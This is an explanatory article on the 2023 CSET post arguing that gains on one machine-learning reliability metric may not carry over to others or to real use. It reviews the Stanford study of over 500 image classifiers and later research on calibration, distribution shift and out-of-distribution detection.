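# "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability": the CSET post, the study behind it and the evidence since

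## What does the post argue, and where did it come from?

Romeo Valentin, an engineering researcher at Stanford University, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher, wrote the short blog post *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* in the summer of 2023 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The post is about machine learning models, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers judge how dependable a model is by scoring it on numerical tests, called reliability metrics. Valentin and Toner argue that a model can improve on one metric without improving on the others, and that gains in the laboratory may therefore not improve its performance in real use.

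Technology companies were pressing for rules that would let them use machine learning in medicine, civil aviation, cars and finance. Engineers and regulators in those fields often have to judge a system before anyone can try it in real conditions, because the trial itself could hurt people, so they rely on tests with stored data. Valentin and Toner ask which metrics would justify confidence that good results "in the lab" will carry over to real use. They also ask whether a good score on one metric implies good scores on others, including ones nobody measured.

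Their evidence comes from a technical paper that Valentin co-wrote, *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023). The paper scored more than 500 image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories, on five reliability metrics. Each classifier was trained to name the animal species in wildlife photographs, find cancer in tissue images, or identify land use from satellite pictures.

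### What "reliable" leaves open

Valentin and Toner start from definitions used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given period and under given conditions. It defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST took both definitions from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022.

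These definitions don't specify what performance a task requires or which circumstances count, and they can't be tested until somebody decides. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and pass marks to human judgement. Corso and colleagues point out that the right pass mark varies enormously between fields. Aviation rules can require no more than one failure in a billion hours, while some parts of medicine accept far higher rates because the alternative treatment is risky too. NIST also wants robust systems to limit harm in uses that their makers did not anticipate, and it is hard to design tests for such uses in advance.

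NIST is now revising the framework, but the definition is still in use. Princeton University researchers quoted it in their comments on a later NIST draft about automated testing of language models.

### The five metrics

To decide what to test, Corso and colleagues read guidance and proposed rules from NIST, the European Commission, the OECD and the US government. They set aside demands on organisations, such as accountability and auditing, and demands that ordinary engineering safeguards can meet, such as data security. They turned the remaining demands, which concerned the model itself, into tests. They matched the demand for accurate output with a test of accuracy on new data. They matched the demands that a system cope with new situations and resist attack with tests of accuracy on changed inputs and on inputs altered to cause errors. They used two tests for the demand that a system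 "fail gracefully", which checked whether the model's stated confidence is trustworthy and whether it can flag inputs it should not handle.

Valentin and Toner explain the five metrics with the example of a model that looks for tumours in medical images. In-distribution accuracy here is the share of correct answers on new images from the same sensor as the training images. It is the metric developers most commonly report.

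Distribution-shift robustness, which the post calls "near-distribution" performance, is how much of that accuracy remains when the images come from another hospital or another manufacturer's sensor. These images show the same kinds of tumour but look somewhat different. In a plain-language summary of the Stanford study, its lead author, Corso (2023), writes that a cancer detector may lose 20% of its accuracy when imaging procedures vary slightly.

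Out-of-distribution detection matters when the patient has a type of tumour that was absent from the training data. A confident diagnosis would then be worthless, so the model should flag the image for a person to look at. Under the previous metric, by contrast, the model should still diagnose images from another hospital correctly. Whoever designs the test decides where one situation ends and the other begins. In a parallel example about self-driving cars, Corso counts suburbs and foreign cities as mildly shifted data for a car trained on familiar city streets, and extreme weather and sensor faults as out-of-distribution.

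Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the tumour model is well calibrated and gives each image in a large group a less than 1% chance of containing a tumour, fewer than 1% of those images will contain one. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60 times in 100 and always reports 60% confidence is well calibrated but too inaccurate for clinical use. A model that is right 95 times in 100 but always reports complete certainty is accurate but overconfident, and its confidence scores don't help a doctor identify the five wrong answers.

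Finally, adversarial robustness is how much of its accuracy a model keeps when someone tampers with an image to fool it. Valentin and Toner concede that this matters less in medical imaging than in content moderation, where people have a motive to disguise forbidden material. The threat is more obvious in Corso's driving example, where someone could alter a traffic sign to mislead the car.

Neither Valentin and Toner nor Corso and colleagues present the five metrics as a full account of reliability. Valentin and Toner say the metrics cover a minimum number of its facets. Corso and colleagues list fairness, interpretability and privacy among the omissions. They add that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so a model's scores alone are not enough to determine whether the system is safe.

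### From weakly related metrics to real-world performance

Most research on reliability considers only one or two of these five metrics. That would be enough if all five rose and fell together, since one test could then stand in for the rest. As Valentin and Toner explain, the hope is that training a model to do better on one metric might improve its general "understanding" of the inputs, and so improve everything else, including performance in the real world.

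Their first reason for doubting this is that, by their account, almost all the changes the Stanford team tried to the training data, the architecture (the model's internal layout) and the training procedure improved only one metric at a time. Methods for improving calibration, for instance, generally did nothing for the other metrics. Valentin and Toner add that Google Research had recently presented similar results.

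Their other example is less well supported. They write that data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with slightly edited copies of its images, helps with near-distribution data but does not clearly improve calibration or the handling of out-of-distribution inputs. Yet Corso and colleagues report that their best augmented models improved on every metric, with the largest gains in calibration. "Almost all" is also the strongest of several wordings. Valentin and Toner's opening summary uses "many", and the technical paper's abstract says only that designing for one metric "does not necessarily constrain others".

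The second reason is that the metrics have only a weak statistical relation to each other. The post combines this with the observation about training changes, but the two are different. The researchers checked whether, across all the models, those with high scores on one metric tended to have high scores on another. Corso explains that they mostly did not, even after the team adjusted for the effects of the training methods. The researchers link this to underspecification, the idea that many different models can fit the same training task equally well and still behave differently elsewhere.

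Valentin and Toner treat real-world performance as one more metric, but one that nobody can fully measure beforehand. If engineers can infer little about calibration from improvements in accuracy, and little about resistance to attack from improvements in calibration, there is no obvious reason why they could infer much about a sixth metric from improvements in the others. Valentin and Toner conclude that unmeasured metrics "might be unaffected" by improvements in the measured ones.

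Valentin and Toner argue only that better scores might fail to help. They do not predict that this will happen or report a case in which it did. The Stanford team compared laboratory metrics with one another and did not study any model in use at a hospital or conservation project. Valentin and Toner are therefore extrapolating from how the metrics relate to one another to how they relate to reliability in real use, which the team did not measure.

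### The hopeful half

The weak relation between metrics can also be useful, because a change that improves calibration may leave robustness undamaged. Valentin and Toner suggest that developers could find such a change for each metric and combine them into a model that is better on every metric. This view is more optimistic than NIST's framework, which warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension and that trade-offs are usual.

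However, the recipe requires what Valentin and Toner call a "complete" set of metrics, because developers can combine fixes only for weaknesses that somebody has thought to measure. They worry about real-world performance because no such set exists.

Pre-training offers a possible way round this. A developer can take a model that has already learned a loosely related task on broad data and fine-tune it, or adjust it to the job at hand, instead of training one from scratch, starting with random settings. For images, the earlier task may be to restore patches blotted out of ordinary photographs. Language models such as the one behind ChatGPT begin similarly, by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In the Stanford experiments, according to the post, fine-tuned models beat models trained from scratch by over 10% on a score that combines the five metrics. Pre-training on more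 than one kind of data, such as images paired with text, gave the best results.

This matters to the main argument because a change that raises several weakly related metrics at once is harder to explain as a narrow fix. Valentin and Toner suggest that such a change may improve the model "on a more fundamental level", in which case it would also be more likely to improve qualities that nobody tested. Their summary of the result is slightly too generous. They write that pre-training improved all the metrics "at the cost of a small reduction in in-distribution performance", but in-distribution performance is one of the five metrics. Corso says more carefully that the best of the fine-tuned models improved on all five.

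Pre-training also brings risks that none of the five scores would reveal. Developers often build on a model that someone else trained, and unless that party discloses how it trained the model, they cannot check the data for bias, private information or copyrighted material. The model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an attacker control its output or extract data. Valentin and Toner add that it is unclear which kinds of failure more pre-training can fix.

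### The advice to policymakers

The post's conclusion is that reliability is not a single property that a regulator can easily measure. A system may adapt well to a new operating environment and still be easy to fool on purpose. Valentin and Toner wrote as the European Union was preparing to have technical standards drawn up for its AI Act, and they warned against using a single technical specification or testing procedure for reliability. They advised regulators to work out which aspects of reliability matter most for a given use, and then how to test for them. For the tumour model, that might mean strict requirements for performance on images from unfamiliar hospitals and looser ones for resistance to deliberate tampering.

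This advice is slightly at odds with the research behind it, because the Stanford team did produce a single number, a holistic reliability score. The score is a weighted average of the five metric scores, with equal weights in the experiments. But Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application, and they acknowledge that averaging hides detail about a model's strengths and weaknesses. They offer the score as one more tool for comparing models. A regulator who used it as a pass mark would make the mistake the post warns about, because a high accuracy score could offset a poor calibration score.

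### Who did the work

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory carried out the research. Anthony Corso led the paper, with David Karamadian, Valentin, Mary Cooper and Mykel Kochenderfer as co-authors. CSET does most of its other research in-house, but it funded this work through Foundational Research Grants, a programme that pays outside technical teams to study questions about AI that could matter for national security in the long term. The programme lists Corso and Kochenderfer as recipients of a grant for work on the progress and outlook of AI reliability. In July 2023 it was also inviting proposals on AI assurance, which means establishing that a system will behave as it should, with up to $750,000 available per project.

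Toner directs the grants programme and has since become CSET's executive director. One of the researchers and the head of the programme that funded them wrote the post together, so it is a well-informed summary of the study, not an outside review.

CSET probably published the post between 13 July and 10 August 2023. Its 10 August newsletter lists the post among new publications, but the July issue does not.

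## How did the Stanford study measure reliability, and what did it find?

Corso and colleagues studied how common training techniques affect the five metrics and how the metrics relate to one another. To do this, they needed many models trained on the same tasks in different ways, and test data that differed from the training data in the ways real-world data would.

### The tasks and the models

They took much of both from an existing benchmark. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten public datasets with help from specialists in each field. They kept only datasets in which a realistic change of conditions makes standard models lose a lot of accuracy. The Stanford team used three of them, all made up of images:

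- iWildCam contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and the model chooses among 182 animal labels. The test photographs come from cameras that took none of the training photographs.
- FMoW contains about 524,000 satellite images, and the model chooses among 62 types of land use, such as a school or a shopping mall. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from later years.
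- Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small patches of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the model decides whether a patch contains a tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, and two others supply one test set each.

Koh and colleagues describe a model that is right on 55.3% of FMoW images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. They therefore judge FMoW models by their accuracy in the worst region. The Stanford team used overall accuracy, which can hide such a gap.

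The team reused 234 trained models that earlier WILDS researchers had published, many of which were built to cope with changed conditions. They trained another 287 using techniques that had done well on at least one of the five metrics in previous work. Tuning so many models carefully was impractical, so they chose the new models' training settings at random. Corso and colleagues warn that a poor result for a technique may therefore reflect poor settings.

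### Five scores and their average

Each metric has a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. For in-distribution accuracy, the score is the accuracy, p, on 1,024 test images.

For distribution-shift robustness, the team divided a model's accuracy under changed conditions by p. They did this for three shifts and averaged the results:

shift robustness = (p₁/p + p₂/p + p₃/p) / 3

Here p₁ and p₂ are accuracies on two real shifts, such as the two unfamiliar hospitals. p₃ is accuracy on ordinary test images with mild artificial damage, such as blurring or a change of contrast.

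The team divided by p because models with higher accuracy on familiar data often have higher accuracy on shifted data too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and the team saw it on iWildCam and FMoW, though much less clearly on Camelyon17. Without the division, the second score would partly repeat the first. But the ratio can give a weak model a high score. A model whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.81 gets a robustness score of 0.90, while one with an accuracy of 0.50 in both settings gets 1.

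Corso and colleagues used three shifts because models that handled one well did not always handle another well. They used the average result rather than the worst because they wanted top-scoring models to do well on all three. The worst result seems to suit that aim better, because a good result on one shift can offset a bad one on another in an average.

The score for adversarial robustness is a similar ratio:

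adversarial robustness = accuracy under attack / p

The team used a standard package that combines four methods of attack. The attacks could change each colour value in an image by at most 3 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. The scores are fairly noisy because the team attacked only 128 images per model. With a sample of that size, a model whose true accuracy under attack is 20% could easily score anywhere between 13% and 27%.

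For calibration, the team used a measure called expected calibration error, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define as follows. Sort the model's predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. If the model was 85% confident on average but right only 75% of the time, the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with fuller bins counting for more. The Stanford team computed it on the ordinary test data and on each of the three shifts, because calibration often gets worse when conditions change. They then turned the four errors into a score:

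calibration = 1 − (average of the four errors) / 0.5

A model that answered yes-or-no questions with 100% confidence every time and was right half the time would have an error of 0.5. With 182 possible labels, a model can do worse, so this score can in principle fall below zero.

To test out-of-distribution detection, the team needed images that a model should refuse to classify. For the wildlife models, it used a mix of satellite images, tissue images, pictures of cells from another WILDS dataset and random noise. A detection method scores how unfamiliar each image looks. Normally an engineer would choose a cut-off score above which the system raises a flag, but the right cut-off depends on how much harm false alarms do. The team avoided choosing one by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen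 foreign image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

The team averaged AUROC over four detection methods. The first uses the model's highest confidence, the second uses its highest raw score before conversion to a confidence, and the third combines the raw scores for all labels. The fourth uses the highest confidence after the image is slightly altered. The choice of method matters, since the R² between the results of two methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.96 across the models. The choice of foreign images also matters, because telling tissue from satellite pictures is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar type of tumour, the example in the CSET post.

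The holistic reliability score gives each of its five component scores a weight of one fifth, but some influence the result more than others because they vary more. On Camelyon17, for example, every model had an accuracy above 0.7, so the team rescaled the range from 0.7 to 1.0 to run from 0 to 1. As a result, three extra percentage points of accuracy add 0.02 to the overall score through the accuracy term, instead of 0.006. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) address this problem by measuring how many standard deviations each score is from the average model's before combining the scores.

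### A worked example

A hypothetical model has an accuracy of 0.80 on familiar images and 0.72, 0.60 and 0.68 on the three shifts. Its accuracy under attack is 0.20. Its calibration error is 0.04 on familiar images and 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12 on the shifts, and its average AUROC is 0.85.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Distribution-shift robustness | (0.72/0.80 + 0.60/0.80 + 0.68/0.80) / 3 | 0.83 |
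| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Calibration | 1 − 0.10 / 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Holistic reliability score | average of the five | 0.71 |

An overall score of 0.71 gives no hint that an attacker could make this model fail four times out of five.

Now suppose a developer applies temperature scaling, a correction to the confidence of a model that has already finished training. A classifier first gives each label a raw score, z, and then converts the raw scores into probabilities. With temperature scaling, the developer divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before the conversion:

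probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(zₖ/T) over all labels k)

If a model gives "tumour" a raw score of 3 and "no tumour" a raw score of 1, its confidence in "tumour" is 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2. "Tumour" still has the higher score, so the prediction stays the same. The developer picks the T that best fits images held back from training.

If this halves all four calibration errors in the example, the calibration score rises from 0.80 to 0.90. With the other scores unchanged, the overall score rises from 0.71 to about 0.73. The model still gives the same answers as before, including the wrong ones.

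Halving the error is a realistic assumption for familiar data. In most of Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the error by more than half, in one case from 16.5% to 1.3%. But they assumed that the data used to choose T and the test data were of the same kind. Three of the four errors in the Stanford score come from shifted data, where the correction may work less well.

### What each technique did

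Corso and colleagues summarise the larger effects as gains in the holistic reliability score. For each dataset, they take the score of the best model in a group and subtract that of the best baseline, a model trained in the ordinary way with no special technique. They average these differences over the three datasets. Because the gains describe the best of many attempts, a developer who trains a single model should expect less. A group with more models is also more likely to include a high score by chance. If scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 50 models would beat the best of 10 by about 0.02 on average, even if the technique did nothing.

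Some techniques mainly affected one metric. In adversarial training, the developer alters the training images to cause errors and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It was the only technique that gave large and consistent gains in adversarial robustness, but it made training about ten times slower. It always reduced in-distribution accuracy and shift robustness on iWildCam, but had little effect on Camelyon17, where models already resisted attacks better. The researchers suspect this is because a model with only two possible answers is harder to push into a wrong one than a model with dozens.

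Temperature scaling nearly always improved calibration, though least on Camelyon17, and left the other metrics more or less alone.

Subgroup-aware training is meant to make a model more robust to shifts. It uses information such as which camera took a photograph, either to find features that work for every camera or to improve results on the worst group. The team found no consistent improvement in the robustness metric, though calibration improved slightly on iWildCam. Subgroup-aware training was the only group of techniques that did not raise the overall score.

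The effect of unlabelled data (images without correct answers attached) depended on the task. In one common method, the model labels these images itself and then trains on those labels. Unlabelled data helped mainly with shift robustness on FMoW, and with calibration and out-of-distribution detection on Camelyon17. The benefits on iWildCam were small, and no single method was best in every case.

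Three other techniques improved most of the metrics. Data augmentation raised the overall score by about 0.08 on average. In their summary of all three tasks, Corso and colleagues report gains in every metric except in-distribution accuracy.

Ensembles had the largest average gain, 0.12, and improved everything except out-of-distribution detection. To build one, the team combined the raw scores of up to five models, with weights that worked well on held-back images. They tried 50 random combinations and kept the best. Some of the gain probably comes from this procedure rather than from having several models. Choosing a weight for a single model amounts to temperature scaling, and "ensembles" of one model became better calibrated. On Camelyon17, much of the benefit came from picking the best model, and ensembles of five did worse than smaller ones.

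Fine-tuned pre-trained models gained about 0.08 on average and more than 0.1 on iWildCam. The team compared four kinds of pre-training: on labelled photographs, on Instagram pictures with their hashtags, on images paired with text, and on images with missing patches that the model had to restore. All four helped on iWildCam, and restoring missing patches most reliably gave the highest shift robustness. Even pre-training on labelled photographs helped considerably on every dataset. Larger models did slightly better on iWildCam and FMoW but worse on Camelyon17.

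On Camelyon17, fine-tuned models were much easier to fool than the baselines, which is the main reason fine-tuning raised the overall score less on that task. The researchers suggest that the many parameters in large pre-trained models give an attacker more ways to fool them, but they did not test this explanation.

### Where the post and the paper differ

Valentin and Toner claim that almost all the modifications improved only one metric at a time. That is fair for adversarial training and temperature scaling, but not for augmentation, ensembles or fine-tuning, which the technical paper lists as comprehensive improvements.

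The post and the paper conflict most clearly over augmentation. Valentin and Toner saw no clear benefit for calibration, whereas Corso and colleagues count calibration among the metrics that improved, and the modest gains on FMoW were mainly in calibration. Both could be right if the post describes typical augmented models and the paper describes the best ones. Valentin and Toner do not explain the difference.

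They also leave out ensembles, the technique with the largest average gain. In his own plain-language summary, however, Corso names ensembles and fine-tuning as the two strategies that improve reliability across the board.

The CSET post is too favourable about pre-training. Its claims that pre-training improved every metric and raised the overall score by over 10% hold for the best models on iWildCam. On FMoW and Camelyon17, however, adversarial robustness was the one metric that did not consistently improve, and on Camelyon17 it fell markedly. Camelyon17 tests tumour detection, which is the post's running example, so readers who relied on the post would miss a serious weakness in the case it discusses.

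### How the metrics relate to one another

To see how the metrics relate, Corso and colleagues divided the models into seven groups by technique and subtracted the group's average from each score. This left the variation among models trained in broadly similar ways. Without this step, if fine-tuning improved both calibration and shift robustness, for example, the two would appear related just because some models were fine-tuned and others were not.

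They then calculated R² for each pair of metrics. R² is the share of the variation in one metric that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. An R² of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Pair of metrics | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and shift robustness | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
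| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and out-of-distribution detection | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Shift robustness and adversarial robustness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shift robustness and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Shift robustness and out-of-distribution detection | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness and calibration | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
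| Calibration and out-of-distribution detection | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Of the 30 values, 24 are below 0.2. Shift robustness here is the ratio of two accuracies, so the low values in the first row are compatible with the finding that a model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data.

Only shift robustness and calibration were related on all three tasks. Models that kept more of their accuracy under changed conditions also tended to have more trustworthy confidence scores. Accuracy and calibration were related on Camelyon17, and out-of-distribution detection was related to several other metrics on FMoW. More accurate models also showed a weak tendency to be easier to fool, as earlier researchers had noticed. Corso and colleagues add that models with much higher or lower scores than those they tested might show other relations.

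By contrast, Hesse and colleagues found that most of the qualities they measured in 326 models trained on everyday photographs tended to improve together, with calibration as the main exception. However, they compared all the models at once, so differences between training techniques contributed to the result.

When the Stanford comparison covers only fine-tuned models, the R² between shift robustness and calibration rises to 0.57 on iWildCam, 0.42 on FMoW and 0.78 on Camelyon17. Several other pairs of metrics also become more closely related. Corso and colleagues suggest that some metrics may become linked when developers start from large pre-trained models.

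## Does it follow that better scores may not help in real use?

Weak correlations between laboratory scores do not show that a better score would fail to help a hospital. Valentin and Toner also need to explain why a model could pass a test and then behave badly elsewhere. The best candidate explanation is underspecification, which Corso and colleagues link to their own results.

### Same test score, different behaviour

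Training a model means searching for internal settings that fit the training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well when tested on new data of the same kind. The model the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting settings.

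Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. Suppose doctors have drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. A model trained on photographs of these lesions may learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. It will then do well on similar photographs and badly on unmarked skin, and other models trained on the same photographs will tend to share the defect. With underspecification, identically trained models have different defects. There may be a sound model with an equally high score, but the developer can't identify it from the test.

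D'Amour and colleagues looked for this by training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds and comparing the copies on stress tests, which probe for particular weaknesses. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They found no statistically clear relation between a copy's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on damaged images.

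They also tested a medical model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random seed used during fine-tuning, and tried them on photographs from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The versions' AUROC scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that chance alone, even with the smaller sample, would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time (z = 2.47, p = 0.007).

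Calibration also varied. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic using the fifth type could not tell from results on the other four which version's confidence scores to trust.

The evidence from a second medical model, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten versions across four skin types. The versions differed by more than sampling noise could easily explain for only one type (798 images, p = 0.03), and the researchers call this result exploratory.

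All these comparisons hold the ordinary test score almost fixed. They show how much models with similar scores can differ on other tests, but not what happens when a developer raises the score. The ImageNet experiments offer some evidence on that, because the researchers repeated them with 30 copies of a larger model pre-trained on a much bigger collection of images. Its ordinary accuracy was 86.2%. On the pixelated images it averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, it averaged 52.0%, compared with 25.9%. Copies of the larger model still differed from one another, but by far less than the gap between the two models' averages.

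### When accuracy carries over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this wider range of scores in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many kinds of model, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. Their project covered more than 3,000 models and included the same three tasks as the Stanford study.

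On FMoW, the satellite task, the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.984 across 162 models, even though Miller and colleagues judged each model by its worst region. On iWildCam, the wildlife task, the R² was 0.881 for models with pre-training and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. The researchers calculated these figures after stretching both accuracy scales, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. Shifted accuracy was usually lower than ordinary accuracy, but developers who improved one could expect to improve the other.

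Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Imagine two classes as two clouds of points, which a model separates with a straight boundary. The shift changes the distance between the centres of the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and it also pushes the points in a random direction. With many features, the result is approximately:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

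Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the accuracy scale. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy gets about 76% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 88%. The random push has little effect because it is unlikely to line up with any particular model's weakness.

An attacker who knows the model, however, can choose the direction that does most damage. This fits the evidence that adversarial robustness does not follow the line. Models trained in the ordinary way usually have little resistance to attack, even when they are very accurate. Pre-training can also move a model off the line if the pre-training data contain information about the shift. On iWildCam, pre-trained models followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that varied everyday photographs may prepare a model for new camera angles. That would matter less for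 satellite images, which are all taken from above, and on FMoW pre-training only moved models further up the existing line.

Camelyon17, the tumour task, showed no reliable linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, equivalent to random guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so differences between random seeds cannot fully explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it, and pre-training on ImageNet did not make accuracy at familiar hospitals a better predictor. Valentin and Toner's warning is therefore well founded for tumour detection, the post's own example.

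Higher accuracy on familiar data can coincide with lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on a version of FMoW in which the region of an image was a misleading clue to its label. They also corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted the corrupted training data perfectly, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when models stopped short of memorising the corrupted labels. Few developers would knowingly accept so many wrong labels, so the experiment shows that the relation can reverse, but not how often it does.

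### Why the Stanford correlations are low all the same

Corso and colleagues saw the same lines on iWildCam and FMoW, yet the R² between their accuracy and shift-robustness scores was only 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. Three features of their method help explain this. This explanation comes from analysing their published method, not from a published rebuttal.

The first feature is the ratio they used. Suppose one model scores 0.70 on familiar data and 0.56 on shifted data, while a better one scores 0.80 and 0.64. Both have a robustness score of 0.8, even though the better model is right 8 percentage points more often on the shifted data. Even in the theoretical example above, where one accuracy determines the other, raising accuracy on familiar data from 84% to 95% would lift the ratio only from about 0.90 to 0.92.

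The ratio suits comparisons of training techniques, but a hospital choosing a model would care more about the 0.64. The ratio is not a complete explanation, though, because Hesse and colleagues also divided shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy and still found that more accurate models tended to have higher robustness scores.

The team removed differences between technique groups before calculating the correlations, but a developer deciding whether to fine-tune needs to know about those differences.

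Sampling noise also weakens the measured correlations, but only in the four pairs of metrics that include adversarial robustness. Each model was attacked on only 128 images, so the standard error of its accuracy under attack can reach about 4.4 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies under attack had a standard deviation of 5 points, a true R² of 0.50 with another metric would appear as about 0.28.

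The low figures are therefore poor evidence that higher accuracy in the laboratory fails to carry over to real use. They better support a narrower claim, that among models trained in similar ways, ordinary accuracy poorly predicts the share of accuracy a model will lose when conditions change.

### Do the other qualities improve together?

Hesse and colleagues base their finding that most qualities improve together on nine measures, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration and how even accuracy is across classes. Their "OOD robustness" measure is accuracy on unusual kinds of picture, such as sketches and silhouettes. It does not measure whether a model flags foreign inputs. They excluded that task, out-of-distribution detection, because the result depends on the detection method.

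Calibration, the main exception, had a statistically clear relation to only three of the other qualities, and accuracy was not among them. The comparison of training methods shows how much this can matter. Hesse and colleagues matched ordinary supervised models, which learn from labelled images, with similar models that had a different kind of training:

| Average score | Supervised, then self-supervised pre-training with full fine-tuning (25 models) | Supervised, then vision-language (24 models) |
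|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| Share of accuracy kept under attack | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Share kept on damaged images | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Share kept on unusual kinds of picture | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

Models that learned from images without labels (self-supervised pre-training) and were then fully fine-tuned did better on most qualities, which supports the post's hope that pre-training brings broad improvements. Their calibration error was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

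Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. Hesse and colleagues tested them zero-shot, without training them on the ImageNet task. In this setup, the model picks the class name that best matches the picture. These models kept all of their accuracy on unusual pictures, on average, but their calibration error was nearly eight times that of the supervised models. A developer who chose one for its robustness and assumed that its confidence scores had improved too would be badly wrong. Valentin and Toner describe this kind of mistake. A later correction such as temperature scaling might reduce the calibration error.

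How the qualities correlated also depended on the type of model. Among convolutional networks, an older design used in ResNet-50, models that resisted attacks better tended to handle damaged or unusual images less well. Among transformers, a newer design, models that resisted attacks better tended to handle such images better too. An engineer therefore cannot safely assume that a correlation found in one type of model will hold in another.

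Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran a more controlled test of out-of-distribution detection in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tried 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, using eight sets of out-of-distribution images. Because every model had the same architecture, architecture could not explain differences in the results.

Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%, and then declined slightly. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.38 in the lower range, −0.082 in the higher range and 0.04 overall. Most models in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, so the rise may be due more to that technique than to accuracy in general. The results in the higher range give developers no reason to expect that training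 for higher accuracy will improve detection.

The pairing of detector and model accounted for 21% of the variation in detection scores, more than the choice of model or detector alone. The simplest detector, which uses the model's highest confidence, had an AUROC of about 91% when it compared foreign images with familiar ones the model had classified correctly. This fell to about 68% when the model had misclassified the familiar images. GRAM, a method that uses patterns from inside the network, scored about 90% in both cases. All four detectors in the Stanford study relied on the model's outputs, so the weak relations between detection and the other metrics may partly reflect that choice of detectors.

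### Tissue models in unfamiliar hospitals

Researchers have recently returned to the problem in Camelyon17 with studies of pathology foundation models, large models that developers train on many tissue images and then adapt to particular diagnostic tasks. If broad pre-training reliably taught these models what matters in an image, they should largely ignore differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue.

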